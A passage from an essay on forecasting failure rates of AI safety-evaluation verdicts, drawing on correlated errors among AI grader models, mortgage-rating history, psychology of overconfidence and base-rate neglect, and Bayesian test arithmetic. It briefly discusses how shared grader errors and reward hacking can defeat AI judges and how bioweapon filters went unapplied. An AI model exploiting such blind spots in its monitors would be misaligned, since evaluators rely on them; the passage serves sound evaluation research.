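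Models can also share safeguards. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Any verdict from those eleven months that assumed the filters covered all use of a model was wrong for the same reason.

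Some factors make failures less correlated. Developers can repair a fault they discover in a shared test, which makes later verdicts less likely to fail. A group of verdicts that spans many years and several generations of tests will probably have a lower average correlation than 50 verdicts from one spring.

### Whether a second checker helps

An obvious remedy is to have several evaluators check each verdict. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ both accept a false claim:

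$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 1% when their errors are independent and 2.8% when the correlation is 0.2.

Researchers have measured this correlation for AI models that judge text, which evaluators increasingly use as graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91%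 of the time.

Better judges do not seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built on small open models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each 91–93% accurate, the correlation was 0.56, which made them worth 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Mixing suppliers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues found that each checker's error rate mattered more than its family. With one method of reading claims from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs.

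These correlations describe several judges answering the same question, whereas $r$ describes verdicts on different models, so they cannot directly replace $r$ in the formula for the share of failures. They show, however, that a verdict based on three AI graders may have little more support than a verdict based on one. If a developer uses the same graders for every model, the graders' shared mistakes also make its verdicts on different models correlated.

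### The ratings of mortgage securities

Before 2008, investors risked enormous sums on forecasts of a failure rate. Banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on each pool, ranked by priority. Junior claims took the first losses, and senior claims lost money only after the junior ones were worthless. The safety of a senior claim therefore depended on the pool's default rate and hardly at all on any particular loan.

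*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A senior claim that fails only if both bonds default has a 1% chance of failing if the defaults are independent, and a 10% chance if the bonds always default together. The same arithmetic gives the chance that two checkers are both wrong. With larger pools, the method produced many securities that looked almost riskless. About 60% of structured securities worldwide had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

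Coval and colleagues tested how fragile such ratings were by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.2 within each pool. They combined the middle-ranking claims on these pools into a new pool and divided it in the same way, as banks often did. The middle-ranking claim on the new pool earned an AAA rating. When they doubled the correlation to 0.4, its rating fell well below investment grade, although the average loss on the original bonds did not change. Raising the default probability to 7.5% also lowered the claim's rating, to the BBB range, and raising it to 10% halved the claim's expected value.

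Both estimates proved too low. The pools held mortgages from the same regions and the same years, so the loans went bad together when house prices fell. Staff at the rating agency Fitch had told an investor in March 2007 that their models would "break down completely" if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. By mid-2008, 27 of the 30 such claims that Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007 had gone from AAA to junk.

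Correlation was only one cause of the losses. Borrowers were also less creditworthy than the ratings assumed, and lenders recovered less from defaulted loans because so many owners were selling at once. Coval and colleagues also report that Moody's had a software error and that banks profited as long as the business continued. They wrote before anyone knew the final losses, so we can't tell from their account how much each cause contributed.

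The agencies had rated companies one at a time for a century, and for that work they could ignore how defaults were related. An AI developer that issues one verdict at a time can likewise ignore how errors in its verdicts are related. But that relationship matters when a regulator asks how likely it is that a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. She is in the position of someone who holds a senior claim, with a far shorter record to go on than the agencies had for corporate bonds. Coval and colleagues recommended treating the default probability and the correlation as uncertain, which would have produced fewer AAA ratings. An aggregate forecast of AI failures could follow the same advice with a statement such as "probably about three in 50, with a one-in-ten chance of 20 or more", which is more informative than "five".

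### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

There is another reason why an aggregate forecast can be better than the individual forecasts behind it. Suppose a forecaster estimates a failure probability for each of 50 verdicts and then averages the estimates. Each estimate differs from the true probability by a bias $b$, which is the same for all of them, plus an error of its own with standard deviation $\sigma$. If those separate errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the average is

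$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If $b$ is zero and $\sigma$ is 8 percentage points, a typical individual estimate is wrong by 8 points, but the average of all 50 is wrong by only 1.1. The forecaster may therefore estimate the average risk very accurately with little idea which models are dangerous. But if every estimate is also 5 points too low, the average is wrong by 5.1 points, and adding another thousand estimates will not bring the error below 5. Experiments are needed to show whether people's errors mostly cancel.

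A bias that all testers share is hard to detect by comparing their results. If they all set their token limits too low, for example, their results may agree closely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without an outside reference or further assumptions, AI judges' scores and disagreements cannot identify an error they all make. For safety verdicts, the outside reference would have to be a set of models whose hazards someone has established by other means.

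### What a correct rate is worth for each case

Ann, who gave each of twenty verdicts a 10% chance of failing, had the rate exactly right but could not tell which would fail. To see what such a forecast is worth, suppose that 10 of 100 models fail. The Brier score divides into three parts:

$$B = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2.$$

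Here $k$ labels the groups of models that receive the same probability $p_k$. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ models, and a share $\bar{o}_k$ of the group fails. The share of all models that fail is $\bar{o}$. The first part is 0.09 in this example, regardless of the forecast. The second part penalizes poor calibration, and the third rewards discrimination. Whenever a forecaster in the table separates out 20 models, 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 80 fail.

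| Forecast | Failures expected in total | Calibration penalty | Discrimination reward | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 2.5% for 80, 40% for 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 1% for all 100 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0981 |
| 2.5% for 80, 60% for 20 | 14 | 0.0080 | 0.0225 | 0.0755 |
| 0% for 80, 90% for 20 | 18 | 0.0505 | 0.0225 | 0.1180 |

A forecast can be more accurate about the total number of failures but less accurate about individual models. Giving every model the base rate of 10% predicts individual cases better than an evaluator who is 99% sure of every reassuring verdict, or one who picks out the right 20 models but is far too certain about them. It does worse than a calibrated evaluator who can tell riskier models from safer ones. It also does worse than the evaluator who says 60% for each model in the risky group, even though that evaluator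 expects 14 failures and the base rate correctly gives 10.

The base rate has an unfair advantage in this table because it equals the rate that actually occurred. A forecaster who said 20% for every model would score 0.1000, slightly worse than the evaluator who said 1%. An error of 10 percentage points is not unusual when the share of failures has a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points.

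If a forecaster knows only that $p$ is 10%, correlation between failures makes her forecast of the failure rate less accurate but doesn't affect her expected score on individual verdicts. When she forecasts 10% for every verdict, her expected Brier score is 0.09 whether or not the failures are independent, because each verdict is scored separately. When she forecasts the share of 50 verdicts that will fail, her expected squared error is 0.0018 if the failures are independent and 0.0194 if their pairwise correlation $r$ is 0.2. The error for the share is therefore 50 times smaller than for a single verdict if failures are independent, but only 4.6 times smaller at this correlation, where the effective number of cases is 4.6.

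## Whether people judge frequencies better than single cases

Averaging a forecaster's estimates for single verdicts won't remove a bias they all share. She can instead estimate directly how many verdicts of this kind usually fail. Psychologists have tested whether people answer such frequency questions better than they judge single cases.

### Confidence in each answer and in the total

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 questions, each with two possible answers. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 were about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, with the cities drawn at random from all those with more than 100,000 people. After each answer, the students stated how confident they were that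 it was right, from 50% to 100%. After every fifty answers, they estimated how many of the fifty were right. A second experiment, with 97 new students, used the same kinds of question.

| Experiment and questions | Answers that were right | Average confidence | Students' estimate of the share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | about 51% |
| First, random cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | about 53% |
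| Second, general knowledge | 56.8% | 71.0% | 52.0% |
| Second, random cities | 74.5% | 79.2% | 63.5% |

(The figures for the second experiment are for students who estimated their total after every fifty questions. Others did so after ten, five or two.)

On the general-knowledge questions in the first experiment, the students were 14 percentage points too confident about their individual answers, but their estimates of how many they got right were only about two points too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this gap between the two judgments the *confidence–frequency effect*. The gap also appeared on the city questions, but there average confidence was within a point of the truth, while the estimated totals were about 18 points too low.

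The students in the first experiment gave almost the same estimate for both kinds of question, although they did far better at answering the city questions. Their estimate for general knowledge may therefore have been accurate only because the true score happened to be close to it. The average error on general knowledge was also small partly because individual errors cancelled out. Of the 80 students, 44 guessed too low, 35 too high and one exactly right.

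The researchers think this happens because the two questions bring different comparison groups to mind. A student who doesn't know which of two cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top league. In 91% of such pairs of large West German cities, the city with the team was larger. If the student has learned this from experience, she will be about 91% confident and right about 91% of the time on ordinary pairs. But quiz writers like surprising pairs. For example, almost everyone wrongly thinks New York is further north than Rome. On questions like that, people are overconfident because they rely on clues that usually work.

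When the same student estimates her total, she recalls her scores on earlier quizzes, which also had trick questions, so her estimate already allows for them. It's about right for a typical quiz and too low for a quiz on cities drawn at random, which is easier than she expects. The theory therefore doesn't imply that people are generally better at judging frequencies, and Gigerenzer and colleagues say so. Either judgment will be wrong if the cases at hand differ from the group the person has in mind.

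Two results from the second experiment support this account. At the end, the students estimated what share of the answers they had marked "100% confident" were right, and 67 of the 97 put it below 100%. In interviews, most explained that they had been certain each time but knew that some of those answers would be wrong, though not which ones. The confidence–frequency effect also shrank when students judged shorter runs of answers, falling on general knowledge from 18.9 points for runs of fifty to 6.9 points for runs of two. With only two answers to consider, a student can remember how sure she was of each, so she bases her estimate of the total on the same information as her confidence.

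### When both judgments rest on the same evidence

Those experiments changed both the wording of the question and the evidence behind the answer at once. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, kept the evidence the same. At Stanford, 206 students rated their own personalities and answered 78 questions about themselves, such as whether they enjoyed gambling and which of two jobs would suit them better. Another 39 students then tried to predict the answers from short personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive".

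Some of the 39 participants read that the profile belonged to one randomly chosen person. They predicted that person's answer to each question and gave the probability that they were right. The others predicted the majority answer among all the students with that profile and estimated the size of the majority. The two groups gave almost the same numbers. Out of 156 comparisons (78 questions for each of two profiles), 18 showed a difference at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 16. Both groups were overconfident, with an average judgment of 72.1% and an accuracy of 59.6%. A repeat in Tel Aviv also found strong overconfidence, with an average judgment of 76.9% and an accuracy of 56.7%.

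The students' errors did not cancel out when they were asked about a whole group of people. For the introverted profile, their estimates of the majority averaged 72%, while the true share was 56%, and they guessed too high on 87% of the questions. They seem to have judged how well each answer fitted the profile, which works the same way for one person as for a hundred. They also neglected the base rate. Other students, who guessed about Stanford students in general without seeing a profile, came closer to the actual answers.

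In both experiments, the results depended on the evidence that people used, which makes the two easier to reconcile than the dispute between their authors suggests. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a sportscaster, who predicts a game by comparing the two teams but predicts how many games he will call correctly from the difficulty of the task and his past results. Asking for a frequency helps if it leads someone to consult a record that she would otherwise ignore. If she has only the profile, she will make the same mistake whether she is asked about a frequency or a single case.

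Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory predicts that overconfidence about single answers will vanish when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject. Brenner and colleagues dispute this, citing a study that drew pairs of American states at random. People were 75% confident about which state had the larger population, but right 68% of the time. Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary of some 25 sets of randomly drawn questions, in which confidence matched accuracy on average. But people were overconfident in all five sets where they got 65% or fewer right, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right. Hard questions therefore seem to produce overconfidence even when nobody has picked them to mislead.

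Much of the dispute was about how far the effect extends. Gigerenzer argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) that several famous reasoning errors vanish once researchers distinguish single cases from frequencies. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had made those errors famous, replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) that judgments of frequency also show large, systematic biases. In one of their earlier experiments, people expected a few pages of a novel to contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place.

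Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never simply claimed that frequencies make all illusions disappear, and that his models predict when frequency judgments are valid. The city questions support him, since his own theory predicted the error there. But the title and argument of his 1991 chapter suggested the broader claim, and Kahneman and Tversky were right to reject it, because an estimate isn't sound just because it is of a frequency.

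### Plans, past records and outsiders

An evaluator who has worked on a model for weeks knows far more about it than a quiz-taker knows about Heidelberg. Research on how people predict when they will finish their own projects is closer to her situation. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the belief that your own project will go to plan, even when you know that most similar projects have run late. They traced it to the *inside view*, in which a person works out how the particular project will unfold. A person taking the *outside view* looks instead at how similar projects turned out.

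Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when assuming that everything would go as badly as possible. Yet students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (correlation 0.77). In the terms used for verdicts, their forecasts discriminated well but were badly calibrated.

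Asking about many projects at once doesn't remove this optimism. In *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, Griffin and Buehler (1999) had students predict the completion of real projects, either one at a time or as a number out of a set. When different students made the two kinds of prediction, both kinds were similarly optimistic and poor guides to what would happen. When the same students made both, the prediction for the set was more cautious, but still too optimistic. After similar studies of general knowledge and base-rate neglect, Griffin and Buehler concluded that predictions about sets of events are no more accurate than predictions about single ones.

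The same person can hold two inconsistent forecasts at once. An evaluator might give each of twenty verdicts a 2% chance of failing and still expect two of the twenty to fail. At least one of those forecasts needs changing. In Griffin and Buehler's study, the more cautious forecast was closer to the truth but still not accurate enough.

If people neglect the past, reminding them of it might help. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 123 students who had one or two weeks to finish a one-hour computer assignment. One group first recalled when they usually finished such work. A second group also recalled this, then worked out what finish date their habits implied and described how they might end up finishing then. The rest got no prompt. In a separate study, outsiders predicted when the unprompted students would finish. The outsiders saw each student's own prediction and deadline, along with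 the student's plans, reported past completion times or both.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who connected it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Outsiders shown the plans | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Outsiders shown the past | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
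| Outsiders shown both | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 |

Recalling the past had no effect by itself. Connecting it to the task removed the average bias, but the typical error stayed the same because predictions that were too late balanced those that were too early. Outsiders who had the past record used it readily and predicted finishing times that were too late. Their errors were no smaller than the students', and perhaps larger. Part of the reason is that the students finished this assignment sooner than they said they usually finished such work, so the record was a poor guide for those who relied on it most.

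In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tested a more structured method, *reference class forecasting*, in four studies. Participants listed several similar projects from their own past and noted how much earlier or later than expected they had finished each one. Some then saw the average of their answers and were told to use it unless they had better information. Predictions became less optimistic in three of the four studies. They had not become less optimistic in two earlier studies, in which participants only reported how late they usually finished.

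In the last of the six studies, with 484 American adults, people who made predictions without the method finished an average of 0.44 days later than they predicted, while those who used it finished 0.42 days earlier. The method had replaced one bias with an opposite one of almost the same size. Seeing the calculated average made no difference. The method also didn't help people tell quick projects from slow ones. In the group that went through every step, the correlation between predicted and actual completion was only 0.09, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 in the other groups. That could be chance in one small group, but Friesdorf's other results also suggest that people just shifted their predictions later instead of using the details of their own history.

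All these participants supplied the record from memory. An independent record might work better, because nobody could distort it while recalling it. But the outsiders in Buehler and colleagues' study had no reason to distort anything, and a record still helped them only to the extent that the new case resembled the old ones.

### Betting on which studies will replicate

Forecasts of scientific replications offer a test with real failures and expert forecasters. When researchers repeat a published study on new participants, some of the original findings don't hold up. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, let researchers bet on 44 replications of psychology studies before the results were in. They used *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves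 as an estimate of the event's probability.

Forty-one of the replications finished in time. The market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of them (71%), better than the traders had done in a survey beforehand. But the average price was 55%, and only 16 of the 41 studies (39%) replicated. Camerer and colleagues (2018) later repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The average price was 63%, and 13 of the studies (62%) replicated. By then psychologists knew how poorly the earlier group had done, which may have made the traders more realistic.

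*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from these two projects and two others, covering 103 findings. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the results, and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56. The aggregate forecast was less impressive, since the average price implied that about 63% of the findings would replicate and 49% did.

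These forecasters could tell strong studies from weak ones but expected too many to succeed, and averaging over 103 studies did not remove that optimism. Someone who knew only the true rate would have given every study 49%, for a Brier score of 0.25. Prices had a correlation of 0.58 with outcomes, so correcting them for optimism could have produced a score of about 0.25 × (1 − 0.58²), or 0.17, but only if the traders had known in advance how large a correction to make. A record of past replications can provide that correction, but not the ability to tell strong studies from weak ones, which came from reading the studies.

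The aggregate forecast here is an average of forecasts for single studies, so the markets don't show whether the same researchers would have done better if asked directly how many of the 103 would replicate. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory suggests they would have, but only if they had a realistic memory of how earlier replications turned out.

### What carries over to safety evaluators

Nobody appears to have asked AI evaluators to judge a set of verdicts one by one and also to estimate how many of them are wrong. Any lesson for evaluators is therefore inferred from research on quizzes, personality profiles, student assignments and replications.

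The inside view is the part most likely to carry over. An evaluator judging her employer's model knows how the team built the tests and why the results look reassuring. If an earlier verdict failed, she can probably name a cause, such as a broken grader or a token limit that was too low, and say that the team has fixed it. Similarly, students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment who finished late rated the cause as more temporary, and more specific to that kind of task, than those who finished on time. Her explanation may well be true, since developers do repair their tests, but a team that has fixed a different fault after each of its last four failures should still expect another failure.

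Money and loyalty could make her bias worse than the students'. The students had little to gain from optimism, whereas her employer may want to release the model. Buehler and colleagues note that the backers of large construction projects may deliberately understate costs to win approval. Asking someone with that kind of motive for a failure rate instead of a probability won't make her candid if the rate is about her own company's verdicts.

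The students' accurate estimates of their totals are much less likely to carry over to evaluators. The students had taken quizzes all their lives and had seen their marks. An evaluator has seen only a handful of reversals, and these don't include the false negatives that nobody discovered. If she is asked how many of twenty verdicts will fail, she has little to go on except her confidence in each one. Brenner and colleagues' students were in a similar position, since they had the same profile in front of them whichever question they answered. Her aggregate forecast will therefore probably be as overconfident as her individual ones.

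The size of the error is also hard to apply to safety verdicts, because quiz-takers were wrong on between a quarter and a half of the questions, while failed verdicts may be much rarer. The nearest comparison is with answers that people considered certain. In the first Konstanz experiment, students were right on 72.4% of the general-knowledge answers they marked "100% confident", and on 90.8% of such answers about random cities. Which figure is closer for safety verdicts depends partly on whether a model resembles the ones that taught evaluators what a reassuring result looks like. For a new kind of model, the lower figure may be closer, because familiar signs of safety could mislead evaluators as a trick question misleads quiz-takers.

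Outside evaluators would probably give more cautious forecasts than the developer's own staff, but that alone is no reason to prefer them. If insiders put the chance of a failure at 5% and outsiders put it at 20%, the outsiders may have been too pessimistic, as the observers of the student assignments were. We can tell which group is more accurate only by comparing their forecasts with a record of outcomes.

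The replication projects suggest a faster way to get such a record than waiting for public reversals. An independent team could repeat a sample of evaluations that had reassuring verdicts, using better elicitation and an agreed test of whether each verdict held. Before the results came in, the developer's staff and outsiders would each estimate the probability that each verdict would hold and, as a separate question, how many would hold in the whole sample. Neither replication markets nor student projects have yet collected both answers from the same experts about failures they had a professional reason to foresee.

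## Base-rate neglect and what a passed test shows

When a model passes its tests, the chance that the verdict is wrong depends on both the quality of the tests and the base rate, which is how common the hazard is among all models of its kind. *Base-rate neglect* means giving the base rate little or no weight once there is evidence about the particular case. An evaluator who does this makes a poor forecast about the model because she has neglected the forecast for the whole group.

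### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Someone who answered 50% when engineers were the minority should have answered 84% for the same description when they were the majority. But the average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

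One description, of an able and well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession. The median answer was 50% in both groups. When the same people judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group, so the useless description had made their judgments worse.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to *representativeness*, meaning that people judge how likely a man is to be an engineer by how closely he resembles their idea of one. In another of their experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although other participants estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The graduate students made this judgment even though they expected predictions based on the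 kind of test behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time.

Resemblance can't explain every case of base-rate neglect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) used a problem in which 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Green, and tests show that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Participants' median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy.

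Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant. She put the numbers from the cab problem into a story about two pump motors, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a device that usually points to the faulty one. The median answer was 40%, although similar stories produced medians as high as 75%. A history of breakdowns seems to be evidence about the motor itself, whereas the number of Blue cabs seems to be only a statistic. An evaluator may likewise think the share of earlier models that were hazardous is irrelevant to the model she has just tested.

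### What survives the criticism

In 1980 Bar-Hillel called the robustness and generality of the base-rate fallacy "matters of established fact". Gigerenzer quoted and disputed this in his 1991 chapter. One of his objections was that the share of engineers in a group is a guide to one man's profession only if someone picked him from that group at random. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the men described to them had been picked at random, but had in fact made up the descriptions. On a television quiz where a panel guesses a guest's profession, national base rates would be a bad place to start, because the producers choose unusual guests.

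Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, tested this with 97 students in Konstanz. When students only read that the descriptions were randomly selected, the two groups' average answers differed by 9.8 percentage points. When they drew each description from an urn themselves, the difference was 17.3 points. Gigerenzer later wrote that drawing from the urn made base-rate neglect disappear, but 17.3 points is only about 60% of the roughly 28-point difference that full use of the base rate would have produced. The objection still matters for AI, because a new model is not a random draw from past models, and choosing a suitable comparison group is itself a problem.

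Gigerenzer also objects that percentages make the problem needlessly hard. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, he recounts driving to the consulate before an HIV test for an American green card and working out what a positive result would mean. He imagined 10,000 German men. Two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 of those without it would also test positive. A positive result would therefore mean a 2 in 52 chance of having the virus, or about 4%. Such counts are called *natural frequencies*.

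Gigerenzer's 1991 chapter reports that 12% of Stanford students solved a similar medical problem when it asked for the probability that one person was ill, and 76% when it used counts. Later studies found a smaller benefit. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis that put success at 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts (natural frequencies). Weber and colleagues found that many people who received counts turned them back into probabilities and became confused.

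Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the research and concluded that people almost always give base rates some weight. They give more weight to base rates that they learned from experience or that are more informative than the evidence about the case. Koehler also objected to calling every departure from Bayes' rule an error, because real base rates are often ambiguous and unstable.

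People often give base rates too little weight when they are shown percentages and a test result, although it is too strong to say that they routinely ignore them. Professional training does not reliably correct this. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems about medical tests. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered incorrectly. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, although senior physicians did better than junior ones.

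Experience corrects base-rate neglect slowly. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (*Mental Models and Learning*, 2024) had people judge a problem with the same numbers as the cab problem 200 times, and showed them the true answer after each round. Their average estimate fell from 64% to 54%, still well above the correct 41%. People who never saw the base rate or the test's accuracy, and had to learn from outcomes alone, reached 46%. Those who had the figures were too confident in their first answer and paid less attention to the feedback. Their average fell to 43% by the end when the researchers told them after the first round that their answer was wrong, and to 44% when they saw a running table of past outcomes. Evaluators might benefit from a similar table, but they would need far more known outcomes than they have now.

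### From a pass to a probability

Let $h$ be the share of models that are hazardous before testing. The test's *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of hazardous models that it flags, and its *specificity* $c$ is the share of non-hazardous models that it passes. A hazardous model passes with probability $1-s$. Hazardous models that pass therefore make up $h(1-s)$ of all models, and harmless ones that pass make up $(1-h)c$. Bayes' rule divides the first quantity by the sum of the two:

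$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s) + (1-h)c}.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 models are hazardous, and the test flags 70% of the hazardous models (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not hazardous | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Of the 78 models that pass, six (7.7%) are hazardous. If the evaluator knows nothing else about these models, her individual forecast for each one is a 7.7% chance that it is hazardous, and her aggregate forecast is that six of the 78 are. Whether a 7.7% risk is low enough for release depends on how much harm would come from releasing a hazardous model and how much from withholding a safe one.

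If the sensitivity is only 30%, 14 of the 20 hazardous models pass, along with the same 72 harmless ones. The chance that a passed model is hazardous is then 14 in 86, or 16%, down from 20% before testing, so a pass is only slightly reassuring. On the better test, a pass cuts the odds of a hazard to a third, from 1:4 to 1:12 (one hazardous model for every 12 harmless ones). Passing a second test of the same quality would lower the probability to 2.7% if the two tests missed hazards independently. The reduction would be smaller if they tended to miss the same hazards.

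The same result means different things at different base rates. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, the chance that a model is hazardous is:

| Before testing | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 57.1% | 96.6% |

An evaluator who ignores the base rate in effect always uses the 50% row. She will think a model that passed has a 25% chance of being hazardous, which is too high if 20% of models are hazardous and much too low if 80% are. So base-rate neglect makes evaluators trust a pass too much when hazardous models are common and too little when they are rare.

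The opposite mistake is to dismiss a flag because hazards are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are hazardous. The test flags 14 of them, along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so a flag raises the chance that a model is hazardous from 2% to 12.5%. An evaluator who calls every flag a false alarm will be right 98 times out of 112, which may make her approach seem sensible, but she will let through all 14 hazardous models that the test found.

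People do make this kind of mistake. Bar-Hillel describes older experiments in which people judged which of two populations a sample came from, and almost always revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required. She argues that an experimenter can make people revise too much or too little by changing how informative the evidence is compared with the base rate.

The stronger the evidence behind a flag, the more it should outweigh a low base rate. If the test flags only one harmless model in a thousand, a flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 2% to 93%. A complete working cyberattack may be evidence this strong, whereas a high score on a multiple-choice test is weaker.

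### Estimating how many models are hazardous

The calculation started from 20 hazardous models in 100, but an evaluator would not see that number. She would see that the test flagged 22. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, warned that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and showed how to correct it. The share of models flagged, $f$, includes hazardous and harmless ones:

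$$f = sh + (1-c)(1-h).$$

Solving for $h$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$h = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

The test flags 70% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones, so it would flag an average of 10 out of 100 models if none were hazardous. It flagged 22, which is 12 more. Replacing a harmless model with a hazardous one adds 0.6 flags on average, so the 12 extra flags imply that 20 of the 100 models are hazardous (0.12/0.60 = 20%).

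The answer depends heavily on sensitivity. An evaluator who believes it is 95% when it is really 70% will estimate that 14% of models are hazardous instead of 20%. She makes a much larger error about the models that passed, because she also thinks the test misses hardly any hazards. The table shows what 22 flags would imply at different sensitivities, with specificity still at 90%.

| Sensitivity | Hazardous models among all 100 | Hazardous models among the 78 that passed | Chance that a passed model is hazardous |
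|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.7 | 0.9% |
| 70% | 20 | 6 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 19.2% |
| 30% | 60 | 42 | 53.8% |

With a sensitivity of 30%, the probability that a passed model is hazardous is now 54%, compared with 16% earlier. The earlier calculation assumed that 20 models were hazardous, in which case so weak a test would have flagged only 14 models. If it flags 22, many more than 20 must be hazardous. Depending on the test's sensitivity, the same testing record can therefore mean that fewer than one of the 78 passed models is hazardous, or that more than half of them are.

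The correction also depends on the specificity, which developers' practices may change. Precautionary ratings, such as OpenAI's in biology, may lower it by flagging more harmless models. The correction will then overestimate the number of hazards unless the evaluator allows for the change.

The estimate is also uncertain because the number of models is small. If the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly and models are independent, its variance is $f(1-f)/[n(s+c-1)^2]$. For 100 models, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with the better test. It is 17 points with the test that has 30% sensitivity, because $s+c-1$ is only 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when AI models grade other models' work and $s+c-1$ is small.

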